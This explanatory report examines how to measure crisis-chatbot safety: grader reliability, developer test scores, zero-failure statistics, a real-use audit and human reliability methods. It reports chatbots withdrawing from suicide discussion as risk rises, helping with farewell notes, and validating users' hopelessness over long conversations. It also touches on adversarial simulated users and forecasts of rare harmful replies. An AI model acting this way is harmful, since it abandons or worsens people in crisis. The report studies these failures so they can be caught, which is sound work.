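An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly require at least 0.70, so 0.77 is respectable in a field without settled standards. But the three clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of the items. When two disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Disagreement was 34% on Guides to Human Care, the dimension most closely related to abandonment.

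OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The upper figure looks like Spring Health's 0.77, but it is not corrected for chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies (an invented figure), they would agree 68% of the time by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreeing 77% of the time would then give a chance-corrected score of only about 0.28.

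The model grader's alpha against the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. This doesn't mean the grader is better than a clinician, because a majority view evens out differences between individuals. When Bentley and colleagues treated the grader as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. Three other models tested as graders scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the majority. Repeated runs of the same grader agreed almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that its ratings were correct.

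Depending on the model, the graders caught 77% to 85% of clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings and missed the rest. GPT-4o also raised false alarms, answering "high potential for harm" in 53 (6%) of about 868 comparisons where an individual clinician had given one of the two milder ratings.

These errors matter little when a chatbot fails often, but they can swamp the result when it fails rarely. Suppose the invented service's chatbot fails seriously in 1% of 1,000 test conversations, and that its grader catches 80% of those failures and wrongly flags 6% of the rest:

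measured failure rate = (0.80 × 0.01) + (0.06 × 0.99) ≈ 6.7%

The grader would flag about 67 conversations, of which 59 would be false alarms, and it would miss two real failures. The operator could estimate the true failure rate from the share of conversations flagged, but the estimate is sensitive to the grader's false-alarm rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations without a failure instead of 6%, the same flagged share of 6.7% would imply a true failure rate of 2.3%. Clinicians can reread the 67 flagged conversations to discard the false alarms, but they would have to read the other 933 to find the two missed failures.

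A grader's agreement with clinicians can also vary with the chatbot being tested. As a grader, GPT-4o had an alpha against the clinicians of 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3, though each figure comes from only 30 conversations. Agreement was also stronger when users were at imminent risk or spoke openly, so the grader seems least dependable on subtle cases. Bentley and colleagues recommend that testers avoid using a model to grade itself and consider pooling several graders. They also want further validation of newer versions of VERA-MH, since its personas and its way of questioning the grader have changed.

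Another option is to have people grade the responses instead of a model. For mPACT, a benchmark from the AI-safety company mpathic, clinicians wrote the conversations and trained clinicians scored every response, according to GeekWire. This avoids the blind spots of a model grader, but people can still disagree about scores, and human grading is hard to repeat each time a developer changes its model.

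### Measuring withdrawal directly

None of VERA-MH's five dimensions measures whether a chatbot pulls back as a user reveals more. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) measured this in OLMo-2-32b, a model with public training data and code.

The researchers took seven risk factors for suicide from a large review of earlier research, including hopelessness, a previous attempt and past self-injury. They wrote a statement for each factor and put the statements in random order for each of five fictional clients. In July 2025, 43 mental-health professionals and trainees played the clients in guided sessions. These participants put each statement into their own words, sent it to the model and marked whether the reply did each of five things: name the risk, show empathy, encourage the user to reach out, give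 a specific resource, and invite the user to continue discussing the problem. This produced 829 scored replies.

For each of the five behaviours, the researchers fitted a model of roughly this form:

log-odds of the behaviour = baseline + effect of turn number + effect of risk factor + participant's tendency + statement's tendency

The last two terms allow for therapists who mark more generously than others and for statements that draw unusual replies.

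OLMo-2-32b invited the user to continue in only 14% of its replies, and did so less often as the conversation went on. When the seventh message disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%), about a sixth of the chance on the first turn.

The model noticed the danger, and the odds that it named the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns. It nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, and it gave a specific resource in 41% of replies. A test that counted empathy and general advice to seek help would have scored it very highly even while it was ending discussion of the subject.

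Judd and colleagues question whether a chatbot should talk less and refer users elsewhere more as danger grows. They cite clinical research in which asking about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts, and treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. They also worry that someone who confided in a chatbot to escape stigma will feel dismissed by such a response. However, the clinical research concerned treatment by people, and their own study measured the model's replies but not how users in crisis reacted to them.

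The experiment covers one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, and only one person scored each reply. Every turn added a risk factor, so the results can't separate the effect of disclosing more from the effect of talking longer. A comparison group that spent seven turns on an ordinary problem could have separated the two. The percentages may not apply to other chatbots, but the study shows that withdrawal can be measured, and the invented service could score the same behaviour under its limit on staying engaged.

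### What the developers' scores measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from their own tests. These are the main results from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

| Developer | Model | What the model had to answer | Acceptable replies or conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, October version | More than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide | 91% (earlier version: 77%) |
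| OpenAI | Latest models in October 2025 | Long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong | Over 95% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Single messages with a clear risk | 98.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-turn scenarios | 86% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Real conversations resumed partway through | 91% |

For the last test in the table, Anthropic had the new model continue real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes replied badly. Users had shared these conversations through Anthropic's feedback button. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. The test therefore measures whether the model can recover from earlier bad replies, but not how often it would give such replies itself.

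The results for Anthropic's older Opus 4.1 depended heavily on the choice of test. It scored 97.2% on single messages, barely behind Opus 4.5, but only 56% on multi-turn scenarios and 36% on resumed conversations. Judged on single messages alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

Two tests from the same developer can also give different estimates of how much a model has improved. In OpenAI's hard conversations, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, a cut of about 60%. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card reports scores of 0.874 and 0.933 for the same two versions on a separate test for expressions of self-harm intent. Those scores mean the failure rate fell from 12.6% to 6.7%, a cut of a little under half.

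Each company also decides what counts as a good reply. Anthropic's criteria for multi-turn scenarios include neither refusing too much nor revealing too much. The main measure in OpenAI's addendum, "not_unsafe", checks only that the model produced nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. A chatbot that withdrew from every conversation about suicide could do well on that measure. Anthropic guards against this by counting refusals of harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of them.

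The test conditions also differed. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt that Claude.ai users get, and OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so ranking the companies by these percentages would be meaningless.

None of the percentages is a failure rate in real use either. To get one, a developer has to know how common each kind of conversation is:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of each kind of conversation × failure rate on that kind)

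Suppose the invented service fails in 9% of hard crisis cases and 0.5% of the rest. If hard cases make up 5% of its 78,000 yearly crisis cases, it fails about 720 times a year. If they make up 30%, it fails about 2,380 times. The test score would be the same either way, and only data from real conversations can show how common hard cases are.

OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, as significantly safer in higher-risk situations than GPT-5.6 Sol. It based this on difficult requests from real use and from people trying to make the model misbehave, including cases where the danger emerges from context. The comparison is encouraging for crisis cases, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns tests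 of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), but it applies equally to a crisis test.

### Hints and long conversations

Independent testers have found that chatbots do worse when users only hint at their distress and when conversations continue for many turns.

In the largest of these tests, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported the results in August, and Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the number of model versions tested at 77. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes, suicide-related creative writing and other tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. A user who makes such a request may never say "I want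 to die", so a test that uses only explicit statements would miss the problem.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) reached a similar result with a different dataset and their own classification of crises. Every model they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, and the models often gave formulaic replies that didn't fit the user's situation. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported a similar result from mpathic's benchmark. Grin Lord, mpathic's chief executive, said that most people show they are at risk "through subtle behaviors over time" rather than saying so directly. Her company helps AI developers prevent such failures, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the other two findings don't depend on its data.

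The invented service's definition of a crisis case leaves out people who only hint at their distress, the users chatbots are most likely to miss. Testers could keep the definition for the main score and report results for hinted distress separately, after checking that the simulated users in those cases do only hint.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the effect of conversation length. Its test, SIM-VAIL, combines five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as permission for a risky act or emotional dependence on the chatbot, to create 30 types of simulated user. Each type had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations with a median length of eight turns. The simulated users were instructed not to ask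 directly for step-by-step help with self-harm or violence, so any harm had to come from the chatbot's response to less explicit messages.

A model grader scored every turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, and the scores tended to rise as conversations went on. They rose fastest for users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and others recovered after concerning responses. Newer chatbots were generally safer than older ones, apart from the Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score and Grok 4 the highest.

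Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that the chatbots' warmth is often part of the problem. A chatbot may agree with a depressed user that everything is hopeless. The user feels understood and withdraws further, and the chatbot then validates the withdrawal. Each reply can look kind on its own, but the harm builds up through repetition. A chatbot can therefore stay engaged all night while making the user worse, so the invented service's clinicians need to score whole conversations as well as single replies.

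Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first but also played most of the simulated users, so its ranking calls for some caution. The model playing the user was searching for weaknesses and could rewind a conversation to try a different approach, which no real user can do. One of the researchers, a psychiatrist, checked the grader using conversations already known to be high or low risk, which are easier to judge than borderline ones. SIM-VAIL is good evidence that risk can build up over a conversation, but its scores don't show how often this happens to real people.

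OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. Its later figure of over 95% and Opus 4.5's ability to recover most of the conversations it resumed suggest that training can reduce the problem. But Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 scored 60% on multi-turn conversations without a system prompt, which shows that the problem remained in September 2026.

### When a helpline comes with harmful help

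If testers check only whether a reply gives a helpline number, they will pass a reply that gives the number and then helps the user finish a farewell note.

Suppose testers sample 1,000 crisis replies from the invented service and find a working helpline in 950 of them. In 40 of those, the chatbot also helps with something dangerous. The service could truthfully report that it showed a helpline in 95% of cases, but at most 91% of the replies were safe, and probably fewer, since a reply can also be cold, confusing or fail to mention the risk. Testers who recorded only helplines could not identify the 40 dangerous replies.

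Scoring rules differ in how they treat a reply that offers both a helpline and harmful help. VERA-MH rates each dimension by the worst behaviour on it and rates harmful content separately from referrals to human care, so a helpline can't offset dangerous advice. mPACT's rubric records helpful and harmful behaviour within the same response. This gives developers more detail, but a helpline could offset the harm if they later combine the two into a single score. For the invented service, the safer rule is to record the helpline and any harmful help as separate results and to fail every reply that contains harmful help.

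## How much evidence a claim of "never" needs

The limits written for the invented service range from 1 failure in 10 cases to 1 in 10,000. If reviewers have checked thousands of cases without finding a miss, that record supports a claim about the classifier's miss rate, but a weaker one than the claim its operator might prefer to make, that the classifier never misses a crisis case.

### What a clean record shows

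Let p be the share of crisis cases that the classifier misses. It catches any one case with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A classifier with a high miss rate is very unlikely to produce a long clean record, so the record counts against high values of p. Statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

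(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The resulting 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 1% after 300 cases with no misses, and about 0.1% after 3,000. The "95%" means that a classifier with a miss rate at or above the limit would have had at least a 95% chance of missing one or more of the n cases.

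A claim of "never" requires ruling out every miss rate above zero. No finite number of cases without a miss can do that, because some rates will always be too low for the test to detect reliably. A classifier that misses one case in a million would get through 3,000 cases without a miss 99.7% of the time, so a test of that length could hardly distinguish it from a perfect one. A much longer test could, but a classifier that misses one case in a billion would probably pass that too.

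The table applies the formula to the invented service, with its 78,000 crisis cases a year.

| Claim: the classifier misses fewer than | Misses a year at that rate | Cases to check if none is missed | Time for that many cases to occur | Cases to check if one is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 780 | 299 | 1.4 days | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78 | 2,995 | 2 weeks | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | About 30,000 | 20 weeks | About 47,400 |
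| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | About 3 million | 38 years | About 4.7 million |

The last column comes from adding the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

A single miss raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.74. The test can still support a claim of 1 in 1,000, but it needs over 50% more cases. The operator should decide how many misses to allow before the test starts, because someone who keeps extending a test until the result looks good will pass too easily.

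A test that allows no misses also fails many good classifiers. A classifier that misses 1 case in 2,000 has half the miss rate allowed by a claim of 1 in 1,000, but it would pass a test of 2,995 cases only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a classifier would have to miss no more than about 1 case in 58,000.

The two weeks in the table are also optimistic, because reviewers have to find the 2,995 cases without the classifier's flags. That means reading a week of conversations from about 2 million users.

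### Why testing runs out

Aircraft engineers faced the same statistical problem decades ago, with far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the program would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

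Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for shortcuts. One was to fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the trend. When they tried this on six experimental programs, they found that exposing the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults causing the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

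Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the answer is simple:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of hours the program has already run without failing. The program has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. The same formula works for cases instead of hours. After 3,000 clean cases, the invented service has an even chance of handling the next 3,000 without a miss, but its chance of handling a year's 78,000 cases without one is 3.7% (3,000 ÷ 81,000).

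Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, which gives a chatbot one advantage over an aircraft. The invented service gets a crisis conversation only about once every seven minutes, so its operator could simulate 3 million of them without waiting 38 years for real ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but point out that the simulated inputs must be realistic and the method of judging each answer must be trustworthy. Testing a crisis chatbot this way would therefore require realistic personas and a trustworthy model grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 6% of good conversations, as one did in clinicians' checks of VERA-MH, 3 million conversations would produce about 180,000 false alarms. Clinicians would have to read every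 flagged conversation to find out whether the true number of failures was zero or three.

Littlewood and Strigini say they did not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although other engineers often credit them with one, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone can pay for. For the invented service, a claim of 1 in 1,000 looks feasible to support, and 1 in 10,000 would be expensive. No test on real cases could support a claim of 1 in a million.

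### Evidence from outside the test

Assessors usually know more about a system than whether it passed a test. For example, its developers may have a good record with similar products. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include that record in a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible miss rates, and revise it as test results come in.

But few people can honestly give a probability for every possible miss rate. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 50% sure that the classifier misses no more than 1 case in 10,000", and the method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits the statement. Suppose the operator wants to claim a miss rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable prior, the good classifiers are only just good enough to fit the statement, and the bad ones are only just too bad for the claim, which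 gives them the best chance of passing the test. After n clean cases:

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

- θ is the assessor's starting confidence, here 50%.
- ε is the miss rate in the assessor's statement, here 1 in 10,000.
- b is the miss rate in the claim, here 1 in 1,000.

With these invented beliefs, the operator needs 3,270 clean cases for 95% confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% sure needs 830, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 5,710. The starting belief has to be stronger than the claim, because if ε equals b, the formula returns θ no matter how many clean cases there are, and the test adds no confidence.

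The method prevents assessors from slipping in convenient assumptions, but it can't establish whether their one statement is justified. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software engineers had often made strong claims for their methods on little evidence. If a team's last five releases all met their target and nobody knows anything else about its methods, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or about 86%. This calculation assumes that the new release resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Even an assessor who was already 90% sure that the classifier missed no more than 1 case in 10 million would still need about 830,000 clean cases, or more than ten years of them, to support a claim of one in a million.

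A programmer can prove that no part of the software can close a flagged chat, instead of observing 3 million chats to see whether they stay open. But the proof is only reliable if it contains no mistakes and the formal description matches the real program and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that although the tools had improved, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Proof also needs a precise statement of correct behaviour, which programmers can write for closing a chat but not for recognising despair in someone's writing.

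The remaining option is to add a separate, simpler safeguard so that the software doesn't have to be as reliable. In 1993, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have other protection. Suppose the invented service's classifier misses 1% of crisis cases, and the model's own reply fails to offer help in 1% of crisis cases (both figures are invented). The user gets no help from either in 1 crisis case in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but in 1 in 100 if they always coincide.

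Independence is a strong assumption. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make the next fail too. Both the classifier and the chatbot may well miss an ambiguous remark about being tired of everything.

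Testing won't easily reveal that redundant versions of a program fail together. Butler and Finelli describe a system that runs three versions of a program and fails only when at least two of them fail together. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would estimate the risk of joint failure to be hundreds of times lower than it is.

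Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple guards around AI, but acknowledge that a guard often needs AI itself to perceive what is happening, as a crisis classifier does. The simplest backup for the invented service would be a helpline link that every user can always see. It doesn't have to recognise anyone's distress, so it still works when a message is ambiguous. But it helps only if a person in crisis notices a link they have seen many times before.

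Some engineers reject failure rates for design faults because they think the numbers encourage self-delusion. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A crisis service has enough cases to be worth measuring, even if no measurement will support the claim that it never abandons a user.

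### What breaks the arithmetic

The 3/n formula assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the invented service gets its 3,000 clean cases by running 100 personas 30 times each. If the classifier recognises a persona once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add less than new personas would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective number of cases = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

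where m is the number of runs per persona and ρ measures how alike the results for one persona are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 770 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. With ρ at 1, they are worth only 100 cases, and the limit is 3%. Real cases can be dependent too, because the same person may be in crisis for several weeks.

Test cases may also differ from real ones. Suppose all 3,000 cases contain explicit statements, but 20% of the people the operator wants to protect only hint. The classifier could miss every one of those people, for an overall miss rate of about 20%, and still get a perfect test result. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment.

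Updates limit how much evidence an operator can collect about any one version of the system. If the operator replaces the model or the classifier every six months, each version receives about 39,000 crisis cases. Even if reviewers checked all of them and found no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 1 in 13,000, and by then the version would be out of use. Evidence from earlier versions applies to the new one only if the operator has reason to think the new one is no worse.

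An imperfect grader can overlook failures. If it notices 80% of the cases the classifier misses, regardless of which cases they are, a result with no observed failures supports a limit of 3 ÷ (0.8n), only a quarter higher than 3/n. This correction doesn't hold if the grader and the classifier tend to fail on the same messages.

Some signs of crisis take a form that no test author would think of. A user of the mental-health chatbot Ash invented a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how strong the thoughts were. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. If the chatbot had missed it too, only someone reading the user's whole chat history would have known that anything was wrong.

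### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

That example comes from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), one of the few published attempts to count missed cases in real use. Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can offer crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier can show a banner. The researchers counted a failure when a user showed a risk of suicide or self-injury and neither layer provided crisis resources.

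The researchers drew two random batches of 10,000 conversations from users who had agreed to research use. A model grader read every conversation four times and flagged possible risk. Two clinical psychologists then reviewed only the conversations that the grader had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
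| Grader runs needed for a flag | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the grader flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave crisis resources anyway | 42 | 35 |
| No crisis resources from either layer | 3 | 0 |

All three failures concerned self-injury, and the psychologists found no one at risk of suicide who had gone without crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues consider all three edge cases. In one, the user wrote only the letters "SH" at the end of a session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user down, again without giving a number, and the user later thanked it. The audit measured whether crisis resources appeared, so the last two counted as failures even though Ash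 may have helped.

The result also supports using a second layer, because Ash offered resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed.

The reported failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations the grader flagged. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08% to 1.1%. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. Leaving those out gives 3 in 536, or 0.56%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 1.6%. Nobody reviewed the 456 conversations caught by the classifier, and if some of them were false alarms, the rate would be higher still.

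Stamatis and colleagues also report failure rates of 3 in 20,000 for self-injury and 0 in 20,000 for suicide risk. Those rates count all conversations, most of which contained no risk for the safeguards to detect. Even if all of the other 533 conversations had involved suicide risk, zero failures would only support an upper limit of about 0.6% on the failure rate, and the limit would be higher if fewer had.

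The fall from three failures to none may not reflect an improvement, because the researchers had made it harder for a conversation to be flagged. In December, the psychologists never saw conversations that the grader had flagged in only one or two of its four runs, the doubtful cases where a miss seems most likely. Zero failures in 224 flagged conversations is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.3%, well above September's 0.5%.

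Stamatis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on the true rate of missed cases, because a case that both the classifier and the grader missed never reached a psychologist. The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for these unseen cases. The psychologists could have estimated how many there were by reading a random sample of the 19,200 conversations that the grader did not flag. Even if they had read 1,000 and found no missed cases, there could still have been up to about 58 among the 19,200, far more than the three the audit found.

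Four of the six authors, including the first, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they have a commercial interest in a low number. They did publish enough detail for others to recalculate it. They found far higher failure rates on published test questions than in real use, and argue for continuous audits instead of one-off tests. The gap is hard to interpret because the tests ran the chatbot without its classifier and mostly scored harmful or overly direct answers, while the audit scored missing crisis resources with the chatbot and classifier both running. Their case for auditing real conversations doesn't depend on this comparison, since only real conversations could have produced the private code.

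### Forecasting failures from small samples

An ordinary test sends each message to the chatbot once and records a pass or a fail, so a message that draws a harmful reply one time in 200 will nearly always pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each message's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many replies to the same message or, for a specific reply, read the probability directly from the model. Developers can then use these probabilities to detect a risk of failure even if no failure occurred during testing.

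The largest elicitation probabilities matter most, because they belong to the messages most likely to cause trouble. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest-scoring messages, the scores roughly follow a straight line:

ln(share of messages that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Fitting a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extending it gives the score to expect from, say, the worst message in 100,000.

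A check of the method used between 100 and 1,000 messages to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The messages sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when 900 messages were used to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply were off by a factor of about 20 on average when the test had 1,000 messages.

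For the invented service, a factor of ten is the difference between 8 failures a year and 78. A forecast that imprecise can't support a guarantee, but it can show an operator that a clean test of 1,000 messages missed a problem. The method also assumes that test messages and real ones come from the same source, so it can't correct for a test that leaves out people who hint at a crisis. The researchers didn't try it on crisis conversations or forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their test sets. The method suits the chatbot's replies better than the classifier, which may produce the same output for a message every time.

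*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Its method, RARETRAP, scores how severe each reply is, keeps the prompts with the most severe replies and searches near them for prompts that produce worse replies. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of the failure. In an invented example, if three stages each keep the worst tenth and 20 of the last 100 replies count as failures, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. RARETRAP produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, while simple sampling would need many thousands to produce a handful of failures that rare.

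In that study, Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of replies that ran on far too long or repeated themselves, which a computer can score exactly. A crisis service would need an equally reliable score for how close a reply comes to abandoning someone. The researchers generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into text, and they caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. The probabilities can still help a developer compare two models on the same prompts.

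Other researchers try to generate rare failures directly, so that developers can study them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of training a model to produce realistic examples of another model's rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by ordinary sampling and trains the model on them. A developer can use the baseline only after finding some failures, and rarer failures take more sampling to find.

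## How much reliability a human response can be credited with

Testing the software cannot show how often a counsellor answers an alert. The invented service allows failure in 10% of cases where a user accepts a counsellor. Chemical plants and refineries have long relied on people to answer alarms, and they use the same figure as a rule of thumb.

### One failure in ten

Process-safety engineers estimate risks to the nearest power of ten with a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability of failure on demand of each independent safeguard. Suppose a tank would overfill once in ten years, the operator fails to answer the level alarm 1 time in 10, and an overflow system fails 1 time in 100 (invented figures). A spill should happen about once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year).

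The operator's 0.1 probability of failure is a convention supported by some analysis. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, expected an operator to fail on about 5% of alarms under the best conditions, and noted that engineers would normally round this up to 10%. Those conditions include a clear alarm, a written guide, enough time and a rested operator with a manageable workload. By their figures, fatigue alone can raise error rates up to twentyfold, which would turn 5% into certain failure. If nobody has written the response down, taught it or practised it often enough, they assumed the operator would fail every time.

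Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also uses a 10% threshold, in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, where an alarm function that fails on at least that share of demands is "low integrity". A company that claims a lower failure rate has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system under the much stricter standard BS EN 61511, the British edition of IEC 61511. HSE doesn't say what reliability to assign to the operator.

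HSE's line applies to the whole chain, from the sensor through the alarm and the operator to the equipment that the operator uses. A good counsellor therefore doesn't guarantee a good safety function. If the classifier misses 1% of cases, 1% of alerts get lost, counsellors fail to answer 5% and 3% of users lose their connection (all invented), the chain fails in 9.7% of cases:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 0.097

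Companies can't always use the 0.1 without further work. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, list four circumstances that call for a calculation or the site's own data:

- The operator has less than 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator has no explicit criteria and instructions.
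- The response involves several people.
- Nothing tells the operator whether the response worked.

The invented service allows an hour, so the first doesn't apply. But its operator still can't simply use a refinery's figure of 0.1, because the response can involve a second counsellor, and a counsellor may never learn whether the user was safe after the chat ended.

### Calculating a person's error rate

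The calculation is called human reliability analysis. One of its oldest methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), breaks a job into small steps, such as picking the right control on a panel, and gives an error probability for each in a table. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) starts from a broad type of task and raises its error rate for conditions that make mistakes more likely:

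error probability = rate for the task × [(maximum effect of a condition − 1) × share of that effect + 1]

HPOG, which publishes guidance on human performance in the oil and gas industry, gives the example of a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill. In HEART, such a task has an average failure probability of 0.16, which time pressure can increase up to 11-fold. An analyst who judges that 20% of the time-pressure effect applies gets 0.16 × (10 × 0.2 + 1) = 0.48. With 40%, the result is 0.80, and with the full effect it exceeds 1, which is treated as certain failure. If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies by a bracketed factor like this one for each. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of each effect the analyst judges to apply.

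Talking to a suicidal stranger is certainly complex, and the category's figure of 0.16 exceeds the 10% that the hypothetical service tolerates. But the category was not designed for counsellors, so 0.16 is a poor estimate of their performance, though it does give a reason to measure it.

Validation studies have found that HEART's results broadly correlate with known error rates. Researchers who later updated the method searched about 35,000 papers, found 175 usable data sources and judged most of the original values consistent with them. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), written for HSE, considered 35 tools and found 17 of potential use in major-hazard industries, according to Risktec's *Introduction to Human Reliability Assessment*. Risktec adds that many of the common methods rely on expert judgement because data are scarce. *Human Reliability Analysis*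 (French et al., 2009) concluded that no method yet combined what researchers know about individuals, teams and organisations.

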